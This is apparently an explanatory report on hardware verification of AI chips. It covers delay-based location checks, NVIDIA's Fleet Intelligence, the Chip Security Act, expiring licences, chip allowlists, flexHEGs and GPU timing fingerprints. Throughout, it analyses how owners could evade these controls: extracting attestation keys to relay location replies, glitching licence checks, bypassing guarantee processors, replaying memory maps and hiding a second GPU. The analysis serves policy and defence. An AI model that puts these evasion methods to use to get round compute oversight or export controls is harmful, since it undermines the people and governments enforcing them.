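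A government order to the provider is much harder to notice. The provider's own staff could carry it out through systems they already control, so more guards wouldn't help. A gag order could stop the staff from telling the customer.

The value of guarded custody therefore depends on who employs the staff and controls the records. If the owner runs the cameras, door logs and inventory, management can have all three records falsified with a single instruction. Custody gives an outside inspector more assurance if another organisation keeps the logs and inspectors choose which servers to open, without advance notice.

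Random inspection is likely to detect large-scale cheating but unlikely to detect the theft of a single key. Suppose an inspector examines 300 of a cluster's 16,384 GPUs, and an examination always reveals tampering. If the owner has tampered with 1% of the GPUs, the chance of finding at least one of them is about 95%. If the owner has tampered with only one GPU, the chance is less than 2%. If a key was extracted without leaving a mark, even inspecting every GPU would not reveal the theft.

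## Can attestation bind the owner of the chips?

In the clusters described so far, a server that fails a check loses something it needs, such as the key to the model weights. An owner who wants to break a rule usually already has the weights, electricity and network, so withholding a key won't stop them. The body that makes the rule needs to attach some other consequence to a failed or missing check.

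| Who makes the rule | What it can use as pressure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A government | Fines, prosecution, refusal of export licences | The chips may be in another country |
| A treaty partner | Its own compliance with the treaty | Each side may distrust the other's chips, reference values and inspectors |
| The chipmaker | Access to new chips, repairs and updates | It wants to keep its customers |

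Most of the practical work concerns the US export controls that restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls only require a chip to stay out of certain countries, but a standard attestation report doesn't include the chip's location, so the verifier has to get it another way.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

GPS is a poor choice, because its signals don't get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an alternative that uses the time a signal takes to travel:

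1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a nonce.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its attestation key and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.

Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and the signal has to go there and back:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

If a round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the key that signed the reply must be within ½ × 0.01 × 200,000 = 1,000 kilometres of the server.

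Suppose an exporter sells a GPU for use in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark server in Singapore. If the reply takes 6 milliseconds, the key is at most 600 kilometres from Singapore. A reply through fibre from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds, so the verifier can rule out Hong Kong but not a neighbouring city in Malaysia. Using several landmark servers narrows the area, because the key has to be within range of all of them.

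The 1,000-kilometre figure assumes fibre. Radio travels through air about 50% faster, so an owner with a private radio link could be up to 1,500 kilometres away. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign also adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but someone who had extracted the key could sign on a faster computer and seem closer than they were.

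Location checks of this kind look cheap. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that they would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million. A demonstration with H100s used ordinary cloud servers as landmarks.

### Extracted keys and silent chips

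The response delay shows where the key is, which is also where the chip is if the key has never left it. An owner who extracts the key can install it in a small computer in Kuala Lumpur, which then answers every request while the GPU runs in China. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each nonce to the GPU, and the extra delay would reveal the forwarding.

A late reply proves little about a chip's location, because the owner can always add delay. If no reply comes, the chip may be broken, switched off, in a warehouse, on a network with no outside connection, or held by a smuggler, so the missing reply proves nothing about where it is.

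Suppose a country has imported 100,000 GPUs. At any time, 2% of them are silent for innocent reasons, and smugglers have taken another 500. An inspector then has to look for 2,500 silent GPUs, and four out of five have an innocent explanation.

Smugglers usually divert chips in transit, according to Transformer, often through a shell company that imports them legally and then disappears. Such chips may never respond to a request. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says that delay checks reveal little during shipping and storage. It suggests using them as a first line of detection, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. A seller could also require each chip to respond within a fixed time of delivery, and refuse further sales to a buyer who can't account for chips that don't.

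Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. They found that signal checks and physical inspections were the two best methods, and that signal checks were more cost-effective. They concluded that the best system would probably combine signal checks with a small number of inspections.

The two methods complement each other. A server can send a request to every chip each hour, but only an inspector can find out why one doesn't respond. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that US prosecutors allege one smuggling scheme used replica servers to deceive inspectors. The inspector should therefore also have each GPU sign a nonce on the spot, a test that a replica would fail.

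### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA introduced a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs an open-source program on each server that reads data from the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. The program supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but it includes cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

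Before the release, an NVIDIA official said that the software would use the GPUs' confidential computing functions and estimate their location from delays in communicating with NVIDIA's servers, according to TRT World. The software can't switch a GPU off. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to install it.

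NVIDIA has since made the software harder to decline. In November 2026, new cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to NVIDIA's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the software, so that they could show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that NVIDIA will check customers' sites after delivery.

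NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, or about six clusters of 16,384. The figure doesn't show how many diverted chips, if any, the service has found. NVIDIA has given no start date for the new duty and hasn't explained how audits will establish location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any penalties either.

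How the program establishes location matters because it runs on the owner's server. An owner can change an open-source program or enter a false address. A signed reply to a timed request is much harder to fake, but on Hopper the program doesn't include attestation, even though the H100 supports it. The duty probably works best on companies that want to keep buying from NVIDIA, since a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment has little to lose.

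### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks for chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. That made it likely to become law, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

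The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Standard reports that chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users.

The act allows inspections or "company attestations" as alternatives to timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An attestation in this sense is a company's own statement, with no cryptography. If the Commerce Department accepted such a statement alone, the act would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify.

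*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, points out two weaknesses in the March text. The text calls for "periodic" inspections, which gives an owner time to prepare unless the visits are unannounced. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. Eastland's sources said the bill changed little in the final negotiations, so both weaknesses may remain.

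Supporters argue that the present controls are failing. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, found that restricted NVIDIA chips still reach China through university purchases and Southeast Asian trade routes. US prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and that about $510 million worth of them went to China within a few weeks. The Commerce Department has few staff to track such shipments. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that location checks could also give honest owners evidence that they have not diverted their chips.

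The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In a July 2025 letter, it and other industry groups had asked for a full technical review first. They warned that the requirements could cost too much and still not achieve their goals.

The claim that tracking may be infeasible now looks weak. Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsors the act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to questions about his account. But NVIDIA's announcement of 30 November relies on software that NVIDIA says can verify a chip's location. The association's claim that the method is untested is stronger, since nobody has published results from a large number of chips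 whose owners were trying to cheat.

Another objection is that foreign buyers may turn to Huawei if they distrust American chips. China's internet regulator met NVIDIA in the summer of 2025 over "serious security issues" with its H20 chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that US experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches.

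A location check needs neither, because the chip only has to sign a nonce. The Center for AI Safety goes further on its campaign page *The Chip Security Act*, claiming that the act forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring one, so a chipmaker could still add one.

Buyers also can't inspect NVIDIA's closed firmware to confirm that it contains only a location check. According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting. The Chip Security Act doesn't require this, but a chip that stops without a licence from a foreign government comes close to what China's regulator described.

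### Licences that expire

RAND proposed two stronger controls in a 2024 report on hardware mechanisms for AI chips, separate from its work on model weights. One was an operating licence that expires, and the other was a "fixed set", which limits which other chips a chip can connect to at full speed.

A licence reverses the problem of silence. Under a location check, a chip that never answers keeps working. With an expiring licence, it eventually stops. One possible design works as follows:

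1. The manufacturer stores the licence issuer's public key in the chip, where the owner can't change it.
2. The issuer signs a licence that names the chip and allows, for example, 720 hours of use. Each licence has a higher number than the last.
3. The chip checks the signature and the number, then counts the hours it runs.
4. When the hours run out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence.

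The chip counts hours of use because the owner could set back an ordinary clock. The counter has to keep its value when the power is off. Each licence has a higher number than the last, which stops the owner from using the same licence twice. The owner can copy the licence to the chip as a file, so the scheme works in a data centre with no outside connection.

The issuer can require a location check before each renewal. A smuggler with a chip in the wrong country could then use it for at most 720 hours. But an owner who had extracted the chip's attestation key could pass the location check from an approved country and send the new licence to the chip. The owner could also try to glitch the chip into skipping the licence check.

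Licences could also stop honest owners from using their clusters. If the issuer's service failed for longer than the hours left on the licences, every chip would stop. A government could refuse renewals in a trade dispute, and anyone who stole the issuer's private key could sign licences for smuggled chips. Longer licences reduce the risk from an outage but give a smuggler more time to use the chips.

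### An allowlist inside the chip

A fixed set is an allowlist of peer identities stored in the chip. The chip connects to the listed peers at full speed and limits or refuses connections to all others. A government might allow the export of GPUs in sets of 64, which could run finished models but would be too small for the largest training runs.

Unlike an allowlist in a verifier, this one works without outside contact, so the owner can't evade it by refusing to communicate. The owner also shouldn't be able to edit it, which makes repairs harder because the issuer has to sign a new list whenever a GPU in the set breaks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that limits on connections could also protect model weights and training data from theft.

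The control depends on training needing fast links. Suppose an owner trains a 41-billion-parameter model across several sets, and each step takes 10 seconds of computing. With 16-bit numbers, the sets have to exchange about 82 gigabytes of gradients:

| Link between sets | How often they exchange gradients | Time per exchange | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabytes per second | Every step | 0.8 seconds | 8% |
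| 1 gigabyte per second | Every step | 82 seconds | 89% |
| 1 gigabyte per second | Every 100 steps | 82 seconds | 8% |

The slow link makes ordinary training impractical, but an owner who exchanges updates less often can recover almost all the lost time. The model may then learn less from each step. A fixed set therefore restricts the owner less as researchers find better ways to train with little communication, and the issuer can't easily tighten a limit built into chips it has already sold.

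### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), proposed in 2025, would let the parties change the rules after a chip has left the factory. Each accelerator would have a guarantee processor beside it that monitors its work and can block anything that breaks the current rules. The design would be open so that both sides of a treaty could examine it.

Suppose a treaty limits the computation in any one training run. Each guarantee processor counts its accelerator's operations and exchanges signed totals with the others in the run. When the combined total reaches the limit, the processors stop the run. An inspector would need to see only the total and would not have to learn anything about the model or the data.

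An update could change the limit, but this flexibility is dangerous because a government that could sign updates alone could disable another country's chips. A treaty could require both sides to sign updates, but either side could then block an urgent security fix.

The guarantee processor is useless if the owner can bypass it. An owner with a soldering iron could connect the accelerator's data lines directly to a network card, or replace the guarantee processor with one that approves everything. FlexHEGs therefore need a secure enclosure around the accelerator and the guarantee processor, with every outside connection passing through the guarantee processor. The enclosure must erase the keys or disable the accelerator if someone opens it.

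The enclosure is the hardest part to build, because of the heat, repair and false-alarm problems that make accelerators hard to seal. It also faces a stronger attacker than usual, because the owner can practise on several chips, destroy a few, and then open the rest without setting off the sensors. FlexHEGs would bind only chips made with them, so an owner with enough older accelerators could use those instead.

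### Timing checks that need no secret

If an owner can extract any key, a verifier could instead measure something about the chip that is hard to copy. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying GPUs by small physical differences during a location check. In small tests, this method correctly re-identified up to 100% of GPUs.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested five rented GPUs from three generations. Their program measures how long each of a GPU's computing units takes to read from different parts of memory. These times vary with distances inside the chip, so they form a map that a customer can record without special access.

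The map was stable. Over six hours at full load, an RTX 5090 produced 358 maps in which the typical reading varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay. The measurements also revealed the type of GPU. A V100 showed a single memory system, while a B200 showed two halves, with a 30-cycle delay for crossing between them. A provider that rented out a V100 as a B200 would fail this test.

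Alpay and Alpay also report 100% accuracy in telling two GPUs apart, but these were different models, an RTX 5090 with 170 computing units and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188. The test didn't show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model, which a verifier would have to do to catch an owner who swapped one H100 for another. They rely on earlier research for the claim that chips of the same model can be told apart.

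Their location test used delays to public internet measurement points:

| GPU or host | Measurement points that replied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 169 | Within 44 km of the claimed site |
| V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site |
| A host in Sofia | 30 | Ruled out nine of the ten wrong cities listed, but not Reykjavik |

For the B200, the closest measurement point received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the host within 79 kilometres of it. Alpay and Alpay discarded one other point whose reply time was physically impossible, probably because its owner had registered the wrong location. The results depend heavily on having honest measurement points nearby.

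Alpay and Alpay argue that the memory map prevents a relay, because a computer elsewhere couldn't reproduce the GPU's map. This seems too optimistic when the attacker owns the machine. The server answers the timed network requests, while the GPU produces its map separately. Producing the map takes about 2.5 seconds on a B200, long enough for a signal to travel around the world several times. An owner could therefore answer the network requests from an approved country, measure the map on a GPU somewhere else, and combine the results. An owner might also record the map once and resubmit it with small random changes. Alpay and Alpay say that their method suits cooperative hosts and that a host can refuse to run it.

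Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, ask how busy a GPU is. They assume that the owner controls both the server and the GPU's firmware, so the verifier can't believe any usage figures they report. It sends the GPU a problem instead and times the answer, and a GPU that is secretly training a model should answer late. They designed four kinds of problem:

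- **Search puzzles.** The GPU tries many inputs until it finds one whose hash is below a target. This occupies its memory and general computing units.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The GPU multiplies large matrices on the specialised units that do most of the work in AI models.
- **Sequential puzzles.** Each step depends on the one before, so extra processors can't speed up a single puzzle.
- **Memory tests.** The GPU stores a large block of random data and has to hash it when a request arrives at an unpredictable time.

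The memory test could show that an owner isn't using the GPU's memory for something else. Suppose the block takes up 40 gigabytes, and the owner moves it to the server's main memory to make room for a model. If the link to the GPU carries 50 gigabytes per second, fetching the block delays the answer by 0.8 seconds, which is easy to notice over a network.

Monfared and colleagues tested the search puzzles by running 300 of them on a T4, a small older GPU. They repeated the test while the GPU ran a small language model that used about 2 gigabytes of memory, and again with a larger one that used about 9. The small model slowed the answers moderately, and the larger one slowed them more.

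The time needed to solve a search puzzle depends on luck and follows an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the mean. The average over 300 puzzles therefore has a standard error of 1/√300, or about 6% of the mean, and a slowdown of a few per cent would be too small to detect reliably. Sequential puzzles gave much more regular times, but they mainly use the general computing units, which do little of the work in training. Running any of these puzzles continuously also takes computing power and electricity away from the owner's legitimate work.

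A slow answer doesn't show what the GPU was doing, since permitted work causes the same delay as forbidden training. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as statistical signs of use, not proof. A fast answer can also mislead, because the tests identify at most the model of GPU. An owner with two identical GPUs could declare one, let it answer every puzzle on time, and train on the other.
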